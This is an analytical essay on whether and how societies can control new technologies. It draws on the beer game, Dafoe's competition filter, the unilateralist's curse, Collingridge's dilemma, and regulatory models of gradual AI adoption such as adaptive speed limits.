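People with business training also handle delays badly, as a board game developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows. Four players run a brewery's supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week every player receives an order from the player below and decides how much to order from the player above, or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order $1.00. Every player puts in $1, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot. Teammates may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

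Customers ask for four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end of the game.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed eleven games played by 44 business executives and students at MIT's management school. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had. The lowest possible costs would be lower still, but the game is too complicated to calculate them. Orders and stocks swung widely in every game. On average, the factories' orders peaked at 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The players typically ran out of beer, built up large backlogs around weeks 20 to 25, and had far too much beer a few weeks later.

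Sterman traced most of this to players overlooking beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares them to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another meal every time the waiter passes. He fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions and found that, on average, they took account of only 34% of what was already on order. The best figure is 100%, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. One factory manager ignored what was on order completely. For three weeks running he ordered two-thirds of what he needed, before any of it had arrived, and his stock ended up nearly three times as large as he wanted. Another factory manager counted everything on order, roughly as a Smith predictor does, and smoothed out even more erratic demand from his distributor.

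Afterwards the players said they had felt helpless. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had been ordering, most drew a steep rise and then a collapse, and some refused to believe the real figures. Their reaction is a problem for Wierzbicki's claim that technology looks uncontrollable only from outside. The players were inside the process, had good information about their own stage and made every decision there, yet they blamed outside events for swings they were causing themselves.

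In an earlier experiment of Sterman's, people managed investment in a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit, and made the same mistakes. That makes it harder to blame the results on the silence, the time pressure or the tiny stakes. Practice does not seem to be a complete cure either. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a simulated new product whose sales generated further sales, and they still did poorly after playing repeatedly to learn. Sterman does not think real managers forget what they have ordered. He suspects that the equivalent in real markets is investment by competitors, which no single firm can see until the new capacity opens.

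### What the equations assume

The equation behind the figure of 1.44 doubling times assumes that the controller knows the process, or at least that the process stays the same while the controller learns about it, so the figure isn't a deadline for regulators. A technology's growth rate can change within a single loop delay, and no technology grows exponentially forever. People, unlike suitcases and viruses, also react to announcements. If companies change their plans when a government proposes a rule, the rule starts to work before it is in force, and the loop delay is shorter than it looks.

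In another respect, the equations overstate how much control delays leave. They assume that every error, even a bad overshoot, can be corrected later. If an overshoot does permanent harm, a controller that would eventually have settled is no use.

In the equations, everyone also agrees on what counts as an error. In the doctor example, everyone accepts the same figure for the shortage. AT&T and the television stations had no agreed figure for how much spectrum telephones should get, and a faster FCC would not have supplied one. The equations also have a single controller, whereas developing a technology involves many people with different aims, and each person's actions are part of what the others are trying to control.

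## If people decide every step, why might the whole still be out of control?

Wierzbicki thought philosophers found technology uncontrollable because they studied it from too far away. But studying it up close also affects what people find. In *How Machines Make History* (1988), the historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing on technology and found that only writers who studied it on a large scale credited machines with shaping history. He argued that writers who studied it up close couldn't. Business historians, for example, stressed how technology had shaped the modern corporation, while labour historians described workers who blunted or rejected the machines their managers brought in.

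Studying a technology up close can make it look more controlled than it is, just as viewing it from a distance can make it look as if it develops on its own. A historian working in a company's archive will find memos, arguments and decisions whether or not the company had any real alternative.

Misa (2009), in *Findings follow framings*, asked what to conclude when methods at different scales contradict each other. He suggested studying technological change at several scales, including a middle one, and working out how to move between them. The middle scale would include things like industries and regulators, which are big enough to constrain an engineer but small enough for a historian to find out who runs them. Few scholars had connected the scales. Brey (2003), in *Theorizing Modernity and Technology*, complained that theorists of modern society treat technology as a black box, while people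 who study technology treat society as one.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, addressed this question in a 2015 paper. He treats scale as a scope condition, a circumstance that determines where a claim holds, so both camps can be right at their own scale. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared them to scientists studying water. Some find that wind makes waves, and others that thrown stones do. Another notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, and the others would be wrong to dismiss her just because she can't explain how the Moon does it.

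One of Dafoe's large-scale patterns is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip makers used the trend as a planning target, so some of its regularity was deliberate, even though it seems no individual engineer could have changed it. That deliberate part is visible only when one looks at the industry as a whole. A pattern alone therefore doesn't show that people lack control. To show that, Dafoe needed a mechanism, and he proposed competition.

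### Competition as a filter

Suppose a new technology gives its users a military or economic advantage. Any group is free to ignore it, but once one group adopts it, the others eventually have to follow or lose resources to the adopter. Over time, most of the groups that remain are adopters, whatever they would have preferred. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. Opponents of determinism say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

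He looked for a society that had chosen to resist the pressure, and found Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. On his account, the government gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, until the country had lost the skill. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

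Japan held back guns for about two hundred years, though it couldn't do so forever. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. So competition limits how long a country can abstain from a technology, depending on how exposed the country is. Most advocates of restraint would probably be delighted if a government could hold back a dangerous kind of AI for even a tenth as long as Japan held back guns.

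The pressure can also build through costs. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity, which local power plants once supplied under local control. Hughes thought this suited British ideas of democracy. Dafoe says local supply lasted until the Second World War, when its extra cost became excessive and Britain adopted a national grid. He adds that a crisis caused by conflict often drives such changes, so the economic and military pressures are hard to separate.

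Close-up studies rarely observe competition directly, because people anticipate it and act before it harms them. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane, and a ministry may buy a weapon because it can imagine losing a war. This also makes the theory hard to test. If officials adopt a technology because they fear a rival who never attacks, either competition or an ideology of national greatness could explain their choice. Dafoe accepts that this is a problem of method. He values the case of Japan because the pressure came from outside and everyone could see it.

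He also says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Governments still respond to claims that they are falling behind a rival, but the filter is stronger in some centuries than in others.

### Ten developers

Even without competition, a group can do what most of its members reject. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous AI system, and each is 90% likely to decide against it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten abstain is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 65%.

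If each developer that has abstained faces the same decision again every year, the number of developers also determines how long the world waits:

| Developers able to proceed | Chance that at least one does in a given year | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 |

To keep the yearly chance that at least one of ten developers goes ahead below 10%, each would have to be about 99% likely to abstain. Completely persuading nine of them would achieve the same result only if the tenth remained 90% likely to abstain.

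Nobody in this example has to be reckless. Suppose the system would do more harm than good, and the developers all want to do good but have to estimate the harm. Some will overestimate it and others will underestimate it. The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, and with ten developers and ordinary bell-curve errors, that person's estimate is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too favourable. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. A developer who notices that nine competent rivals have looked at the same project and declined it should suspect that she has made the mistake.

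The risk that somebody proceeds depends heavily on whether developers decide independently. Real developers read the same research and may see the same warnings. Suppose there is an even chance that a clear warning appears, and that each of ten developers is 1% likely to proceed with a warning and 19% likely without one. Each is still 10% likely to proceed overall, but the chance that at least one does is 49%, compared with 65% if they decide independently. If the warning does appear, that chance is just under 10%. Shared evidence of danger therefore reduces the risk more than the same average amount of caution applied evenly in all circumstances.

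When one developer proceeds, competition gives the others a new reason to proceed too, so the first defection may lead to more. The two mechanisms work together, with an outlier acting first and competition spreading what it did to other developers.

### Inventions that arrive together

The founders of Mechanize go much further in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom. They think AI that replaces human workers entirely is certain to come, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so the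 founders benefit if readers believe it.

They begin with simultaneous invention, which Heilbroner had also used as evidence. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and his co-founders quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought it was the discoveries made only once that needed special explanation.

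Coincidences like these can happen without any fixed route, by the same arithmetic as with the ten developers. Suppose ten workshops are trying to solve the same problem, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year. In the year when the first solution appears, there is a 40% chance that two or more workshops find it. This requires only that several people are working on the problem with similar tools. Hall and Héroult could both use electrolysis in 1886 because other people had built generators that supplied enough current. Their coincidence shows that invention comes quickly once the prerequisites exist and people are looking, but not that the prerequisites had to exist by 1886.

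Sometimes nobody builds a technology for a long time even though the prerequisites exist. Drago mentions a Greek mechanical computer from the second century BC that tracked the heavens, and says nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s that nobody completed until 1991. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. He tells the story to show that people eventually do whatever is possible, but in this case it took about 170 years, and by then electronic computers had made the machine obsolete.

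Barnett and his co-founders give an example from AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe makes a similar point about AI generally. The basic ideas behind neural networks, which today's models use, existed long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap enough, he argues, any PhD student can experiment, so a breakthrough is unlikely to take much longer.

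The richest company in the world can afford a new technology long before a student can. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $100,000 in about twenty years. Better methods would shorten that wait, but a society that could restrain a few rich companies might still delay the technology by a decade or more.

Drago thinks particular decisions brought general intelligence, an AI able to do most of what people can, decades closer. Google published its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars promised by donors who expected no return. It then released ChatGPT, which most people inside the company didn't expect to succeed. These were real decisions, but decades seems too high an estimate. If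 Google had kept the transformer secret, other researchers working on the same problem with the same chips might have found it or something similar within a few years, for the reasons Dafoe gives.

### Aztecs and Spaniards

Separate societies also arrive at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and his co-founders point out that both civilisations had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, monumental buildings, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

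Barnett and his co-founders also list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented independently, but it is a weak example. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago rejects that explanation because a person can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The lack of strong animals surely made wheels less useful, even if it doesn't explain everything. The example is also compatible with the argument Barnett and his co-founders make, since they allow that each society worked within local constraints. But we can infer less about AI from similar outcomes as they allow for more local variation.

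A list of similarities also leaves out when each society developed them. The Spaniards who arrived in 1519 had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and the Aztecs had none of these. A lag of a few centuries is a small deviation from a common path over ten thousand years, but it helped the Spaniards conquer the Aztecs. Convergence is evidence about whether a technology will arrive, but weak evidence about when it will arrive or who will have it.

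Convergence also doesn't show that the order of inventions is fixed. Some orders are fixed, since nobody can make a telescope before learning to make clear glass. But Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. Dafoe thinks people could have invented the seatbelt before the car, and Drago says people can build stronger defenses without first building stronger weapons.

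Dafoe thinks claims of path dependence, the idea that early choices lock in later ones, are often overstated. People sometimes say that electric cars could have become dominant early in the twentieth century if someone had invested in them. He suspects that costs and benefits would have led to much the same path anyway. Wiblin suggests, as a compromise, that early investment might have brought practical electric cars five or ten years sooner. That would be modest control over history, but five or ten years is a long time if people need it to make something else safe.

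### Incentives and substitutes

The essay's remaining argument, about incentives, is the most serious of the three because it doesn't depend on ancient history. A tool that helps a cleaner still needs a cleaner in the room, whereas robots that clean by themselves let a company clean a thousand rooms with no staff. The same reasoning applies to almost any job, so companies that automate fully will beat those that don't, and a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. This is Dafoe's filter operating over a very short time.

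Barnett and his co-founders acknowledge that societies have rejected some technologies, but they argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, although delaying it or regulating its use may be possible.

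This is much narrower than the claim about the stream. Drago calls the whole thesis unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology people didn't develop must not have offered a decisive advantage. The charge is fair if they judge the advantage afterwards. They could answer it by saying in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage and how soon people will build them. They have said that AI offers one, but not how soon people will build it.

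Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that claims of inevitability need a date, because almost anything will happen given the entire future. He would replace "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone could then claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is 10-inevitable, and others could dispute it. He adds that even a true claim about the distant future is no reason to act now, just as the fact that everyone will die someday is no reason to die today.

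Borretti argues that superintelligence is not inevitable within a decade because so few people can build it. He says there are really only two frontier companies, both in the same city, and that each step forward costs hundreds of billions of dollars. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted and which even North Korea managed to build. Two seems too few, since he also names DeepMind as a third place that the leading researchers move between and says China is in the race. But the number of developers matters. In the table above, going from ten developers to two, with the same caution per developer, lengthens the average wait from a year and a half to more than five years.

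Borretti shows that somebody could stop, but not that they want to. Two companies that are both determined to proceed are no safer than twenty. The number is also small partly because of the cost, so it may not stay small. He argues that the economic incentive is weaker than it looks, because people would lose control of a superintelligent economy and so would never enjoy its wealth. That could persuade a government, but it wouldn't persuade Barnett and his co-founders, who expect medical cures and abundance, or a company that thinks its own system will be the safe one. People compete for the advantage they expect, even if they are wrong about it.

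Drago also says that people who believe an outcome is inevitable have no need to recruit for it. This is a little unfair, since Barnett and his co-founders say openly that they want to hasten full automation, and people can hasten something that would happen anyway. But if they can hasten it, people can change the timing. And if a company can bring one technology forward while others keep their own pace, it can also change the order, contrary to the essay's claim that the order is roughly fixed. Drago has a stake too, since he co-founded the company Workshop Labs and wants talented engineers to build AI that helps workers compete.

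### Every capability, eventually

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is similar to the Mechanize thesis but more careful. As Sandberg quotes it, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture covers capabilities such as flight rather than particular machines. Nobody will ever build most possible machines, because their number grows exponentially with the number of parts.

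Sandberg thinks the conjecture can hold without technology having a logic of its own, because many separate people make the decisions and any large group contains some outliers. For example, even one developer with a 10% chance of proceeding each year has a 65% chance of doing so within ten years and a 99.997% chance within a hundred. As long as the yearly chance stays above some fixed positive minimum, the long-run probability approaches certainty, but the average wait can be one year or a thousand, depending on that chance.

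So the conjecture leaves almost entirely open when technologies are developed, and Sandberg says the same about their order. A policy that delayed a technology for five centuries would be compatible with it. The conjecture also can't settle any present dispute about AI, since no amount of successful restraint so far would count against it.

The order in which technologies arrive matters even if the world would eventually develop them all, because some could end the process. Sandberg imagines a world in which people had spread to other planets before discovering nuclear weapons, which would have made them much less likely to die out in a nuclear war. If the weapons come first, a war might destroy civilisation before anyone settles another planet. Development would then effectively cease, so the conjecture would still hold. Sandberg sees the conjecture as a good reason to use coordinated action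 to try to keep it from coming true. Barnett and his co-founders draw the opposite lesson from a similar premise, mainly because they expect the outcome to be good.

### Deciding together

All of these arguments assume that groups choose separately and compete for resources. That was true for most of history, which is why bans have a mixed record at best. But the ability to coordinate changes over time. International bodies, inspection and fast communication didn't exist when Cortés sailed. Dafoe's point that military competition has declined implies that the filter can weaken, and people may be able to weaken it on purpose.

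AI might also reduce that ability. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems outperform people in more and more roles, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Firms replace workers, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and states rely on AI for administration. Each step could be an ordinary decision made for good reasons, while the people who might object lose their wages and then their influence. This would be the clearest case of people deciding every step without controlling the overall result.

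Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would notice what was happening, argue about it, organise and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who uses the open door to argue, contrary to Dafoe, that people choose once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to slide into powerlessness without serious opposition, but he doesn't show that the opposition would be strong or early enough to outweigh competition. A country whose workers successfully block AI could end up in Japan's position, with its rivals determining how long the block can last.

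Coordination could greatly reduce the risk in the example of the ten developers, who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good. If each acts alone, there is a 65% chance that the project goes ahead. If all ten agree to follow a majority vote, at least six have to make the same mistake, and the chance falls to about 1 in 6,800. Shared errors would raise that chance, perhaps a great deal. The reduction comes entirely from the rule for combining their judgements, since each developer is as fallible as before. But the rule works only for those who accept it, and a single equally fallible developer outside the agreement brings the chance back up to 10%.

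## Can anyone act early enough and still know enough?

A vote among ten developers helps only if most of them can recognise a harmful project. While a technology is new, they may have little evidence, and by the time the harm is obvious, the technology may have spread too far to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

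Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could predict how it would affect the air or social life. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but so much depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

### Making mistakes cheap

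Most attempts to escape the dilemma have relied on better prediction, which Collingridge thought was hopeless. He argued that people deciding about a new technology often don't even know which outcomes are possible, so they can't assign sensible probabilities to them. He advised choosing technologies and decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage would be small and soon undone.

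Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He studied them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A country that builds many small power stations can stop after the third if the design is bad, while one that builds a single giant station may take ten years to find out. But the giant station may produce cheaper electricity if nothing goes wrong, so keeping the option to stop can mean paying more for power.

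Some mistakes are also hard to detect because their effects make them look correct. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners who fear shortages make generous forecasts of growth in demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast seems to have been right. Nobody finds out whether the country could have managed with fewer stations and better insulation.

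### Technological momentum

Thomas Hughes, the historian whom Dafoe cites on British electricity, gave an account of why late control is so difficult. He also used London's electricity as an example of a technology that people shaped while it was young. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) counted 65 electrical utilities in greater London early in the twentieth century, with 49 different types of supply system. A Londoner might toast bread, light the office and read at home with different kinds of electricity. British engineers were as capable as German or American ones, but a series of laws, starting in 1882, caused this fragmentation by keeping suppliers within local government boundaries so that local governments could regulate them.

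As such systems grow, they acquire what Hughes called technological momentum. He used the idea in his 1983 history of electric power, *Networks of Power*, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). In the collection that Smith edited with Leo Marx, Hughes argued that society's influence on technology best explains young systems, and technological determinism mature ones. He thought the two camps could both be right at different times, whereas Dafoe thought they could both be right at different scales.

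*Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, describes how this happens. An organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, and its members stop exploring alternatives. The surroundings also change. Americans who adopted the private car also built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport, so a commuter who would now prefer a tram cannot take one.

Momentum doesn't last forever, though, as Britain's later move to a national grid shows. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* adds the three phases in its title to Hughes's, so a mature system can still change or shrink.

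*Momentum* also offers a partial way out of the dilemma. A country that adopts a technology late can study the technology's effects elsewhere while it is still free to design its own system. This worked best when technologies took decades to spread. Fink and colleagues found an average lag of six years for the internet, which gives a latecomer far less to study before it has to choose.

### Knowledge comes by degrees

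Croy objects that Collingridge's advice requires predictions that Collingridge said nobody could make. Monitoring a technology and keeping alternatives available costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out how much it was worth spending to detect it. Croy adds that mistakes are bound to happen but may be trivial, and that an urgent problem, such as finding a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible approach.

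He also argues that people can know something about a technology's effects before it is too late to act. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. He recommends developing several alternatives at once, including some that are easy to correct, and choosing between them as knowledge improves. This is a sensible amendment, but someone has to keep paying for the alternatives. Collingridge thought competition tended to reduce their number, because rivals try to perfect the same technology instead of exploring others.

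Acting early is not the only cause of ignorance. In the 1930s the scientist Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Waiting would not have helped much if everyone still relied on him. Collingridge blamed such errors on secrecy, unequal funding for experts on different sides, and the dominance of a few experts in a field. A government can act on all three while a technology is still young.

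Collingridge wanted groups with different interests to share power over technology, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology. Vetoes also conflict with his main advice, which is to keep decisions easy to correct, because any group that profits from a mistake can block its correction.

### How gradually should society adopt a risky technology?

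Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the trade-off between acting early and knowing more. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest schools might be unable to give up AI language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

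A planner who wants the best result for society should switch a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance that the sector is stuck × loss if it is stuck

Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming, and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. More sectors therefore pass the test each year, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

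In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies that only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, and 78% after 40.

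If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This is partly because damage in the model grows with the technology's capabilities, and partly because the planner values next year's output 4% less than this year's. When output grows almost that fast, distant gains count nearly as much as immediate ones, so delay sacrifices little. At these rates, the new technology's output a century from now counts for 82% as much as its output today. Few governments are that patient, so the 60-year figure should not be taken as a schedule. The result also depends on damage being large, because faster growth calls for faster adoption if each sector's damage would be smaller than its output.

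Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early and may do so in the wrong order. Pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media companies, so the sector that ought to wait longest might go first. A separate tax for each sector could change the order if the regulator knew enough about the harms, while a uniform tax could only delay everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder policy, which bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and prove that some version of it is always better than no regulation.

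The model's main weakness is its assumption that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. But according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. If that is right, society would learn much less from twenty years of hardly using a technology than the model implies, and using it more widely in order to learn would reduce society's control over it.

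### A speed limit that moves with the news

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn by doing, when a firm scales up the technology and sees what happens, and by waiting, as time passes at the same scale. Learning by doing is risky because scale can never be reduced, while learning by waiting postpones any benefits.

In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up. Scale can mean how widely the firm deploys the technology or how far it has developed it. The technology is either good or bad, and its benefit or harm grows with scale. The firm doesn't fully share society's interests, because it bears less than its share of the harm or captures more than its share of the gains. It may also know things the regulator doesn't.

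The regulator could tax the firm, fix a permanent maximum or do something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator sets a maximum scale for each period based on what it knows by then. The firm may choose any scale up to that maximum without charge.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good. At full scale, it is worth +10 per period to society if good and −50 if bad, and both values are proportionally smaller at smaller scales. There are two periods, and the second counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

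At full scale, the technology is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 a period on average. Going to full scale at once is therefore worth −2 − 0.9 × 2 = −3.8.

Now suppose that a regulator caps the scale at 10% in the first period, and that this small trial reveals whether the technology is good or bad. Society loses 0.2 on average during the trial. If the technology is good, the regulator lifts the cap and society gains 10 in the second period. If it is bad, it can't be withdrawn, so it stays at 10% and society loses 5. The total is −0.2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) = +6.1.

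The right policy depends on when the truth appears and what it takes to reveal it:

| Policy | When the truth appears | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | At any time | −3.8 |
| 10% first, then full scale if the technology is good | After period 1, through use | +6.1 |
| No use first, then full scale if the technology is good | After period 1, without any use | +7.2 |
| 10% in both periods | After period 2 | −0.38 |
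| 10% first, then full scale anyway | After period 2 | −2.0 |
| No use in either period | After period 2 | 0 |

Waiting is better than a small trial if time alone would reveal the truth. If only use would reveal it, society learns nothing by waiting, and the trial is the best choice. But if the truth doesn't appear until after the second period, even the trial loses money, and society does best not to start.

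Waiting becomes worthwhile again when the future is longer. If there is a third period that counts 0.81 times as much as the first, holding the scale at 10% until the truth appears after two periods is worth +5.3. The same policy would be worth +11.8 if the truth appeared after one period.

The trial also has to be big enough to reveal the harm, but each extra 10 percentage points of scale in the first period lowers its value by 1.1, so a trial at 65% of full scale is worth almost nothing. This is a problem for side effects that appear only once millions of people use a product. Trials can also wrongly suggest that a technology is safe. If the 10% trial misses half of all bad technologies, its value falls from 6.1 to about 2, and if it misses three-quarters, its value is close to zero.

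The example also shows the value of Collingridge's remedy, which is to keep decisions reversible. If society could reduce the scale without loss after learning the truth, going to full scale at once would be worth +5.2 instead of −3.8. Reversibility is therefore worth 9, which is the discount factor of 0.9 times the 20% chance of harm times the harm of 50. Croy is right that this calculation requires some idea of how likely and how large the harm is, but a rough idea may be enough. With the same payoffs, the 10% trial is better than both full scale and no use if the probability that the technology is good is between about 49% and 90%.

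### What the two theorems claim

If the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, it loses 10 a period at full scale where society loses 50. Going to full scale at once is then worth +11.4 to the firm, and the trial only +7.6. Without a rule, the firm will choose full scale, which is worth −3.8 to society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem applies to a regulator who doesn't know how much the firm knows or how little harm it bears. The adaptive limit guarantees society at least as much as it would get if the regulator ran the technology itself, using only its own information. In the example, this guarantee is 6.1. No other policy can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

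The hard part of the proof is showing that the firm won't do worse than the regulator would. The cap stops the firm from going too fast, so it can only choose to go more slowly. A firm that is more eager than society to expand will hold back only if it has reason to fear bad news, and in that case society would want it to hold back too.

This guarantee covers the worst case, but the cap can leave society worse off in better cases. Suppose the firm already knows whether the technology is good. With no rule, it would go to full scale if the technology was good and stay out if it was bad, which is worth 15.2 to society on average. The cap reduces this to 8, a loss of 7.2. If the firm instead knows no more than the regulator, the cap makes society better off by 9.9. On average, the cap is therefore better than no rule unless the firm is more than about 58% likely to know the truth.

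The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. If it announced a permanent cap of 10%, it would want to abandon the cap as soon as the technology proved good, because society would otherwise lose 9 in the second period. A firm that expected this would not take the announcement seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive limit is the only policy that both offers their full guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. The theorem assumes that the regulator wants exactly what society wants, so it doesn't apply to a regulator that raises the cap because the industry is lobbying for it.

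A slower pace can also buy time to make a technology safer. If researchers have an even chance of fixing a bad technology during the trial, the trial is worth about 7.5 instead of 6.1. In this version of the model, harms are no easier to fix at a larger scale and may be harder, which can be a second reason to go slowly.

When a cap changes as new information arrives, investors can't be sure what the regulator will allow, and neither theorem covers this drawback. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Discouraging investment in this way may be acceptable if the technology is dangerous, but it would also slow down a good one.

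Both theorems assume that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and stop the firm from exceeding the cap. For AI, it isn't obvious what to measure, since a model can become more capable through better training methods while the number of chips and users stays the same. The theorems also assume a single firm. In practice, a rival not subject to the cap could go to full scale and cause the harm anyway. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner likewise faces no foreign competitor.

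### Was the 2023 call for a pause premature?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable.

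In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the call for a pause seems premature in hindsight. They say that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that scaling them up has taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. They think AI may still be some distance from warranting any policy action.

The absence of significant harm is weak evidence for this view. In the two-period example, going to full scale at once is a bad bet, but it turns out well 80% of the time, and observers would then think the cap had been unnecessary. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, a little over three years without a disaster should lower the estimated chance of one ever happening from 20% to about 18%.

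A better reason against the pause is that it would have postponed what people learned from scaling. But a fair comparison would also count what they could have learned or made safer during the pause. The letter asked for at least six months, whereas an adaptive limit would have depended on what developers and regulators found out.

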